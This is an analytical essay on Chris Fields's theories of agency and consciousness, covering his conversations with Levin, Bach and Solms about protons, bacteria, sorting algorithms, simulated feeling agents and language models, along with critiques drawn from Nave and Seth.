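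This follows almost automatically from Fields's mathematics. If a bacterium is separable from everything else, then everything else is separable from the bacterium, and the same equations describe both sides of the boundary. But this symmetry establishes little, because it holds for still sugar water as much as for a rival cell, and only the rival's behaviour depends on what it can get from the bacterium.

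Where the environment does contain rivals, a system benefits from knowing who caused what. Levin showed Brash a picture of a gall, a growth that a wasp embryo induces a leaf's cells to build. Levin raised the same problem in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation between Joscha Bach, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*, where he asked how a system can tell whether it is learning or somebody is training it. Fields replied that people have complicated machinery for deciding which events are their own doing, but that this machinery is only "a heuristic solution to an undecidable problem". He added that it is debilitating when the machinery goes wrong systematically.

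The 2022 Theories of Everything conversation has one chapter on this question of acting or being acted on and another on babbling, the trial movements and sounds through which infants discover what they can control. Jackson remembered Fields talking about babbling in an earlier discussion and used the word for his own subject, the random variation in molecules from which new functions evolve.

### The proton that captures an electron

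Fields told Jackson that all active inference agents can organise part of their environment into a package that they keep close. He included protons among these agents. A proton can capture an electron to form a hydrogen atom, or a neutron to form a deuterium nucleus. Fields said the proton is then "much happier" in terms of its free energy, and the result is a larger system with its own Markov blanket and generative model. A cell does something similar when it divides, by gathering material from its surroundings and packaging it as a copy of itself.

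When a proton captures an electron, the pair releases 13.6 electronvolts, and when it captures a neutron, about 2.2 million. This is ordinary energy, whereas variational free energy measures how badly a system's inputs fit its model. One can make the two agree by giving the proton a model in which low-energy states are the probable ones, but then saying that the proton reduces its free energy only repeats that it ends up in a low-energy state. The electron also pulls on the proton exactly as hard as the proton pulls on it, so one could equally say that the electron captured the proton.

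The hydrogen atom raises a further difficulty in Fields's own terms. In its lowest state, the proton and the electron are entangled, so the proton no longer has a state of its own. He can reasonably say that a new agent, the atom, has replaced it. But he had told the course that every system's goal is to preserve its identity, and in that case the proton hasn't done so.

### Bach on codes, cells and storms

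The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach opposed Fields most clearly on particles, although the two began by agreeing about *error-correcting codes*, which store or send information with enough redundancy to repair damage. The simplest kind repeats each bit three times, so someone who receives 101 can take a majority vote and read 1.

Bach proposed in the 2024 meeting that things that last are codes of this sort. A hand moving through bathwater makes many patterns, and most vanish, but a vortex keeps circulating. He suspects that particles are like that vortex. Molecules also spring back when squeezed. Bach starts to speak of agents with cells, which control future states by modelling what might happen to them.

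Fields agreed and restated the idea in terms of the free energy principle, which holds that anything that persists has to keep its boundary intact. Bach objected that the boundary has to last in time, not in space, and Fields explained that he meant a boundary in the space of possible states. If a system is an informational structure, he said, keeping that structure consistent "just is being an error correcting code".

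Levin then asked whether something can be an error only if somebody expected otherwise. He said that chemistry doesn't make mistakes but embryos do, as birth defects show. Fields agreed that a usable code needs prior communication, because three bits mean nothing to a receiver who doesn't already know which question they answer. He described an error as a mismatch between what a system sees and what its earlier exchanges led it to expect. By this standard a vortex isn't a usable code, since there is no message it was supposed to preserve. A tadpole is a better candidate. Levin had told Brash that an eye that starts out in the wrong place on a tadpole's head eventually moves to the right one.

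The disagreement came when Levin asked how far down such language should go. Bach said the lowest level is "just mechanical". A vortex needs no intelligence to form, and intelligence becomes possible only once lasting particles can link into structures with several stable states and exploit differences in energy, as living things do. He thought it probably impossible to build intelligence from subatomic particles alone. The cell was his smallest example of an intelligent system, but not necessarily the simplest. Cells are so complicated that a storm system on Jupiter might have become intelligent before the first cell did. One could test this by simulating the storm from basic physics and checking whether the real storm departs from the simulation in ways that only memory and a model of the future could explain.

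Fields accepted that planning for the future takes some complexity, but he wouldn't say where it begins. He pointed out that at very high energies even what people call a particle is a complicated mess, and that nobody has the technology to see whether such things interact as agents at their own scale. Physicists identify objects at a resolution they can observe, then extend the idea of an object to scales too small to observe. He thought the smallest intelligence people could study was probably a cell or some bounded set of chemical pathways.

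So in practice Bach and Fields put the smallest observable agent in nearly the same place. Bach argues that there are no agents below it, while Fields says only that nobody can check. But Fields also told Brash that particles of one kind are identical and that people tell them apart only by position. If two protons in their lowest state are identical, neither contains a record of its own history, so neither would qualify as an "interesting observer" in Fields's course, which requires a memory.

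Fields does recognise differences of degree. When a participant in the Active Inference Institute course asked what a single phospholipid, one of the fatty molecules in a cell membrane, could measure, he said he wanted to address such questions in the sixth lecture, on biology. He guessed that a phospholipid has no representation of itself and that a bacterium has some. *E. coli* may represent space in one dimension, telling front from back but not left from right. He also told Gunnar, who had asked about Bach's argument, that computing and self-maintenance are distinct, because molecules and his laptop both compute but cannot rebuild themselves.

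### Sorting algorithms and future benefit

Levin offered Bach and Fields a much simpler candidate. His group had found that ordinary sorting algorithms, the short programs that put a list in order, sometimes go backwards to make gains later. He calls this delayed gratification, and nobody had programmed it in.

A small example shows how this can happen. Bubble sort compares neighbouring numbers and swaps any pair in the wrong order. Starting from 2 4 1 3, it produces 2 1 4 3, then 2 1 3 4, then 1 2 3 4. If progress means the number of neighbouring pairs in the right order, the scores are 2, 1, 2 and 3, so the program gets worse before it gets better. If progress means how few pairs anywhere in the list are out of order, the counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and it never goes backwards at all. The delayed gratification in this case belongs to the choice of score. (Levin's group also tested how simple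 systems get round barriers, which this example doesn't cover.)

Fields proposed a stricter criterion, under which an agent must be able to "operate on its own environment for its own future benefit". For the sorting algorithms, he remarked, "the environment is us". People keep and copy programs that sort well, but bubble sort fails the test because it does nothing to bring that about and would run the same way if everyone were about to delete it.

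Levin replied with the example of a system that moves through a maze while giving off a substance that repels it. In a dead end, the substance builds up and drives the system out. The system therefore changes its environment in a way that affects what happens next, and Fields called the example "a good limit to be pushing". Whether it passes depends on whether leaving the dead end benefits the system, for instance by helping it last longer.

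A bacterium that swims to food plainly passes this test, but the proton doesn't. Nobody has ever observed a proton decay, and as far as anyone knows it will last just as long without an electron as with one, so it has nothing to gain from having one.

### What is distinctive about living things

The philosopher Kathryn Nave uses this difference to criticize the free energy principle in her 2025 book *A Drive to Survive*. The principle describes things that persist by keeping to a limited set of states, which a rock does better than a bacterium. In Nave's view, the bacterium differs because it is unstable and has to keep rebuilding itself from new material, so its activity affects whether it continues to exist. A principle that fits both equally well therefore leaves out the reason for calling the bacterium an agent.

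In *A Tale of Two Principles*, Guénin-Carlut (2026), who contributed to Fields's course, develops a related objection from the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Guénin-Carlut argues that no description with a fixed list of measurable quantities can capture how organisms keep remaking their own structure.

Friston and Fields had partly answered Guénin-Carlut's point in the Jackson meeting. Friston said that an organism's attracting set also changes, but more slowly than the organism's behaviour. Fields added that what counts as the system can change too, and he brought up the proton in making this point. That allows for growth and evolution, but it doesn't answer Nave's complaint, because it puts the proton and the dividing cell under the same description.

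Fields and Levin accept that consequence. They call electrons and rocks "negligibly cognitive" and cells significantly so, and they deny that there is a sharp line between living and nonliving things. On their view, the origin of life is partly a problem for cognitive science, because it involves deciding what level or type of cognition makes a system worth calling alive. They propose to settle such questions by usefulness, so placing a system on the spectrum of agency means claiming that tools from behavioural science help people study or control it. Levin's work on cells and tissues can be tested against that standard. For the proton, however, physicists already predict capture from charge and energy, and Fields offers no further prediction that depends on calling it an agent.

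## Consciousness, feeling and artificial systems

Fields extends consciousness well beyond brains. In *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness* (2021), Fields, Glazebrook and Levin use the word for the capacity to have experiences of any kind, however simple. They dismiss the philosopher David Chalmers's *hard problem*, which is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all, as "a set of intuitions to be overcome". They ask instead what a bacterium or a person is aware of, and how that awareness affects behavior.

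Chalmers has also posed the meta-problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. The 2022 conversation on Theories of Everything has a chapter on the "meta hard problem", presumably the same problem. A good explanation might weaken the intuitions that Fields wants people to overcome, though an intuition can still be right even if we know what causes it.

Minimal physicalism gets its name from how little it assumes beyond Fields's definition of an observer. The main rule is that a system can be aware of something only if it has a reference frame for it. In *E. coli*, the standard behind the switch between swimming and tumbling is the usual proportion of a protein called CheY that carries a phosphate group. (Fields and his co-authors have the switch backwards, since a high proportion makes the cell tumble, but the example works either way.)

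The rule implies some limits on experience. *E. coli* passes genes to other cells through a thread that it extends at random, so it can mate without detecting a mate, and therefore without experiencing one. Swarms of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* kill and eat other microbes. They seem to detect prey and food with separate systems that don't communicate, so they would have no way to connect killing prey with eating it.

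These conclusions are all about what a system *can't* be aware of. A thermostat has a standard for temperature and none for colour, so by this rule it can't be aware of colour, but the rule doesn't establish that it is aware of warmth. Fields and colleagues rely on evolution to credit bacteria with any experience. They argue that neurons use much the same molecular and electrical mechanisms as other cells, and that there is no obvious point in the history of life at which awareness began. This argument is reasonable for organisms, but it doesn't cover machines, which aren't part of that evolutionary history.

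Fields acknowledged a related limit in his May 2023 conversation with Richard Watson, a computer scientist who studies evolution, on Thoughtforms Life Podcast. Levin had suggested that a successful theory of consciousness would tell you how to put yourself in another creature's state, and Watson asked whether LSD would then count as a theory. Fields said that published theories specify what an entity can be conscious of and are "not about what it's like at all". The same is true of minimal physicalism, which deliberately leaves out what any particular experience is like. When a biologist calls an overheated bacterium stressed, listeners fill in the feeling from their own experience of stress.

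Minimal physicalism resembles panpsychism, which Fields discussed with Naidu in *Chris Fields*, in applying from molecules upward. But panpsychists usually hold that matter has some experience by its nature. In minimal physicalism, a system's awareness depends on its reference frames, and some systems may have only trivial ones.

### Solms's simulated agent

Solms hopes to build a machine that feels, to show that a machine can have experiences. In his first meeting with Fields, on Thoughtforms Life, he said that consciousness probably began when organisms became aware of how well their bodies were doing. He traces such feelings to arousal systems in the upper brain stem. Solms cited the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote on his blackboard that he didn't understand what he couldn't create, and asked whether engineering a feeling machine was the right way to test the theory.

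Fields thought it well worth trying. He said people might just as plausibly convince themselves that they had already built one "in some sense". Either way, someone would have to persuade everyone else that the system had the experiences claimed for it, or even those it claimed for itself. He suspected that the solution would be "generational, not argumentative".

Solms agreed that young people no longer seemed dismayed by talk of sentient machines. Fields suggested a reason. He cited a paper by the psychedelics researcher Robin Carhart-Harris in which, he said, psilocybin use was consistently linked to a stronger sense of relatedness to nature, while the use of other psychedelics wasn't. Concern about the climate, he suggested, might be strengthening the same sense, and so making people more willing to believe that plants and microbes are conscious.

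Fields may well be right about how opinion will change, but that wouldn't make the new opinion correct. A drug that makes someone feel kinship with a rock changes only the person. People could likewise come to accept chatbots as conscious simply by growing up with them.

Solms then described the agent his team was building. It is a program in a simulated world, and it needs energy, air and rest. Air runs out faster than energy, so the agent must keep detouring for air on its way to where it expects to find energy. Bumping into things damages it, and only rest repairs the damage, but it can't look for energy while resting. Once the agent has mastered this world, the team moves the energy and makes air scarcer at one end. A small hill lets the agent find out which version of the world it is in, so it has to learn that exploring is sometimes worth more than heading straight for supplies.

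Solms argued that an agent like this has feelings. It keeps track of its own condition as well as its surroundings, and that condition is good or bad for the agent itself because it can't survive if its needs go unmet. It also can't simply add its needs together, since a full store of energy doesn't help an agent that has run out of air. It has to register each need as a different kind of thing while constantly checking how confident to be in its current plan, and Solms said that those "just are feelings."

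A sceptic can accept everything except the last step. A program can track energy and air separately by storing two numbers in different places, and it can respond differently to each without either having a felt quality. A laptop does this with its battery level and its temperature. Solms could reply that a laptop's existence doesn't depend on choices it makes under uncertainty. That makes his agent a better candidate for feeling, but he would still need to show that such choices amount to feeling.

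He also wanted to put people into a virtual-reality version of the agent's world, to see whether they felt worse at the points where, judging by the numbers, the agent would. Fields said this was very much like a video game. He thought plenty of data must already exist on how players feel, and that researchers could add physiological monitoring or recordings of brain activity. But the players would bring human feelings into the game. If they panicked as the air ran out, that would show how people react to the threat of suffocation, and the program might still feel nothing.

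### Priorities, monitors and new behaviour

At the third meeting, in May 2023, Fields gave his own account of how feeling might begin (Thoughtforms Life, *Conversation between Mark Solms, Chris Fields, and Mike Levin 3*). He started from agents that can measure the world in several incompatible ways, meaning that the order of the measurements affects the results. Such an agent has to consist of separate parts, each measuring its own piece of the boundary. Each part can register its own share of variational free energy, but none registers the total, so the agent needs another component that monitors the others to estimate it. Fields called this "the beginnings of an affect system", where "affect" is the psychological term for feeling, and said that the brain stem or midbrain in effect does this job.

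Solms also had in mind the periaqueductal grey, a column of midbrain tissue about 14 millimetres long in humans, which receives error signals from all the systems that regulate the body. He thinks it mainly determines which need the organism acts on first. An organism that has to choose among its needs must be able to tell them apart, and Solms didn't see how it could do so unless each had its own felt quality.

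Fields's remarks about bacteria are a problem for that argument. He thought *E. coli* might have several kinds of stress and nothing that integrates them. Yet a bacterium can't respond to everything at once. Its energy is limited, and the genes for one response can interfere with the genes for another, so a cell that runs out of one sugar may have to switch off some genes before it can use a different sugar. In animal cells, too, one signalling pathway often shuts down competing pathways. A cell's physical arrangement can therefore determine which need comes first without any part of the cell comparing them, so seeing a system put one need before another isn't enough to show that it feels either.

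Levin complained at the same meeting that talk of qualia, the felt qualities of experience, concentrates on receiving things and neglects what it's like to decide what to do. Solms disagreed, placing qualia in the system's control centre. Fields blamed the language, which he said came from people who regarded perception as passive. By Newton's third law, a physical observer can't be acted on without acting in return, so a truly passive observer would have to be "supernatural". This supports including action in any account of perception, but the law applies to all physical objects, so it can't by itself show which of them have experiences.

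At the fourth meeting, also on Thoughtforms Life, Solms proposed a behavioural test. In it, an organism meets a problem that its reflexes and instincts can't solve. It tries things at random, feels which one is working, continues with it, and knows what to do next time. Fields asked how new a behaviour has to be to count, since a single cell may only be doing something familiar in unfamiliar circumstances.

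He mentioned one of Levin's experiments as a possible case. When flatworms are put in water containing barium, their heads burst, and over the next couple of weeks they grow new heads that barium doesn't harm. Only a couple of dozen genes behave differently in the new heads, although flatworms never encounter barium in the wild. Solms said that a familiar response to a new problem could mean the organism had recognised an analogy. It could also have mistaken one thing for another and been lucky.

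Fields suggested studying tool use, which depends heavily on analogy and occurs in many species. A child learning to use toy tools is delighted when they work and frustrated when they don't. But ordinary learning programs also try actions at random, keep a score and repeat whatever raises it, so judged by behaviour alone they would pass Solms's test. Solms might accept that, since he said at the first meeting that he thought people had already built feeling systems, and not only his own team.

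Solms asked whether an objective criterion for feeling was possible. Fields responded by proposing research into how worms and paramecia adjust the confidence they place in different signals. He also suggested *E. coli*, though he admitted that this might be a stretch. Such work could reveal a great deal about how the mechanisms of feeling evolved. But it would only help determine whether Solms's agent has feelings if those mechanisms are enough to produce feeling wherever they occur, including in a program.

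### Larger minds

If a mind can have parts with their own inputs and models, people might be parts of a larger mind. Solms told Fields at the first meeting that he could easily think of himself as made of smaller agents but found it much harder to think of himself as part of a larger one. Fields then asked what could make it evident to him that he belonged to a larger system "whose experiences I am not having, cannot have". He said he could conceive of this only very abstractly, and that the free energy principle supplies the abstract language. He wanted the question added to the agenda of a symposium Solms was planning in Cape Town.

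The 2021 paper helps explain why a part would have no access to the experience of the whole. Panpsychists face a *combination problem*: they must explain how many small minds could add up to a large one. Fields and colleagues reply that reference frames can combine only within a single system. Two systems use their frames to measure different environments, because each system's environment includes the other. A larger mind would therefore need reference frames of its own and wouldn't be a blend of its members' experiences. A company, for example, compares its cash with its budget, and it can run short of money while every employee is well off. The comparison happens at the level of the company, but that is no reason to think the company feels worried.

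Fields talked about still larger systems with Gunnar in *The Physics of Free Will*. The free energy principle makes no assumption about size, so he saw no reason not to ask what an ecosystem can know about its surroundings. He didn't assume that larger systems are cleverer. He said that one of his cells would be "really dumb" in his environment, and that he would be really dumb in the cell's. People can imagine what it's like to be the climate system and even write poetry about it. He left open whether anyone can test such ideas, and added that it wasn't clear anyone had tried.

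Fields also thinks of parts of the brain as agents. At the fourth Solms meeting, Levin asked what would happen if he kept a piece of brain stem involved in consciousness alive in a dish. Solms said that it wouldn't produce consciousness outside its normal loop with the rest of the brain. Fields said that the cells would still be agents with their own expectations, and that an experimenter would have to reproduce their usual inputs closely before they would behave as they do in the body.

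### Language models

In a June 2024 conversation with Fields on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, Bach called a large language model a "radically Fristonian machine" because it learns to predict the next piece of a text by minimising prediction error. The comparison is only partly right. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, so its training can reduce surprise directly, without using variational free energy as a substitute. But active inference also includes acting to change future inputs, and in this kind of training the model only revises its predictions.

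Bach suspected that consciousness works differently, maximising coherence by imposing order on a somewhat chaotic material until the whole behaves like a single agent. Fields asked whether there was "any operational difference between those two".

Predicting text well can conflict with giving consistent answers. Suppose half of a model's training texts give a shop's opening time as eight and half give it as nine, with no clue to which is coming. The best predictor gives each answer a probability of one half, so its average surprise is 1 bit and two of its answers will disagree half the time. Giving "eight" a probability of 0.9 would reduce disagreement to 18 per cent but raise the average surprise to about 1.74 bits. The conflict shrinks if the rest of the text reveals who is writing and each writer is consistent, because predicting such a writer well requires consistency.

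Bach answered that language models become coherent only "in the limit". He said that a model trained on the whole internet with almost all the computers on the planet is almost coherent. Fields replied that one could say the same of people, most of whom "are not coherent all the time". That is a fair answer to the view that occasional incoherence rules out a mind, but it doesn't address Bach's other point, about how much training the models need to become coherent. Bach admitted later in the conversation that he had no tested formal definition of coherence.

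They were talking about the models of mid-2024. By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires staying fairly consistent over long stretches of work.

Fields made his broadest claim about AI to Gunnar, saying that it is a transition for people "on the order of the transition to having language". He grouped AI with writing as an outside resource that lets groups of people work out things they otherwise couldn't. He doesn't discuss AI safety, risk or regulation in that interview, in the conversation with Bach, or in the first, third and fourth Solms meetings.

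### Whether a conscious system has to be alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the opposing case in "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025), rejecting the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness. He argues that we can't separate what a brain does from what it is, the way we can separate software from the computer running it, because neurons are living cells that have to keep themselves going. He connects experience with the brain's predictions about the state of the body, and through them with metabolism and the self-rebuilding that Nave also stresses. On this view, conscious AI is unlikely along current lines but more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

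Fields begins from some of the same ideas. In the 2021 paper, the self consists of functions that every organism has. Each organism monitors its energy, physiological condition and bodily integrity, and responds when any of these is threatened. Even *E. coli* can switch to new sugars, repair heat damage and cut up the DNA of invading viruses. But Fields treats these functions as information processing, and his physics makes no assumption about what a system is made of. He and his co-authors therefore include engineered systems in their account of consciousness, while Seth doubts that the functions would be enough without the living material.

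Even so, Fields's physics gives less support to Solms's program than his encouragement suggests. Fields's observers have to draw energy from their surroundings to record anything. The "energy" of Solms's agent is a number in a computer's memory, and the computer has all the power it needs whether that number is high or low. Solms called the agent's needs "just ciphers" at the fourth meeting.

A robot that had to recharge itself before its battery ran out would avoid this difficulty, and Solms also talked about the feelings of such a robot. It would probably not be enough for Seth, because a robot with a flat battery can start again when somebody plugs it in a month later, while a starved cell falls apart.
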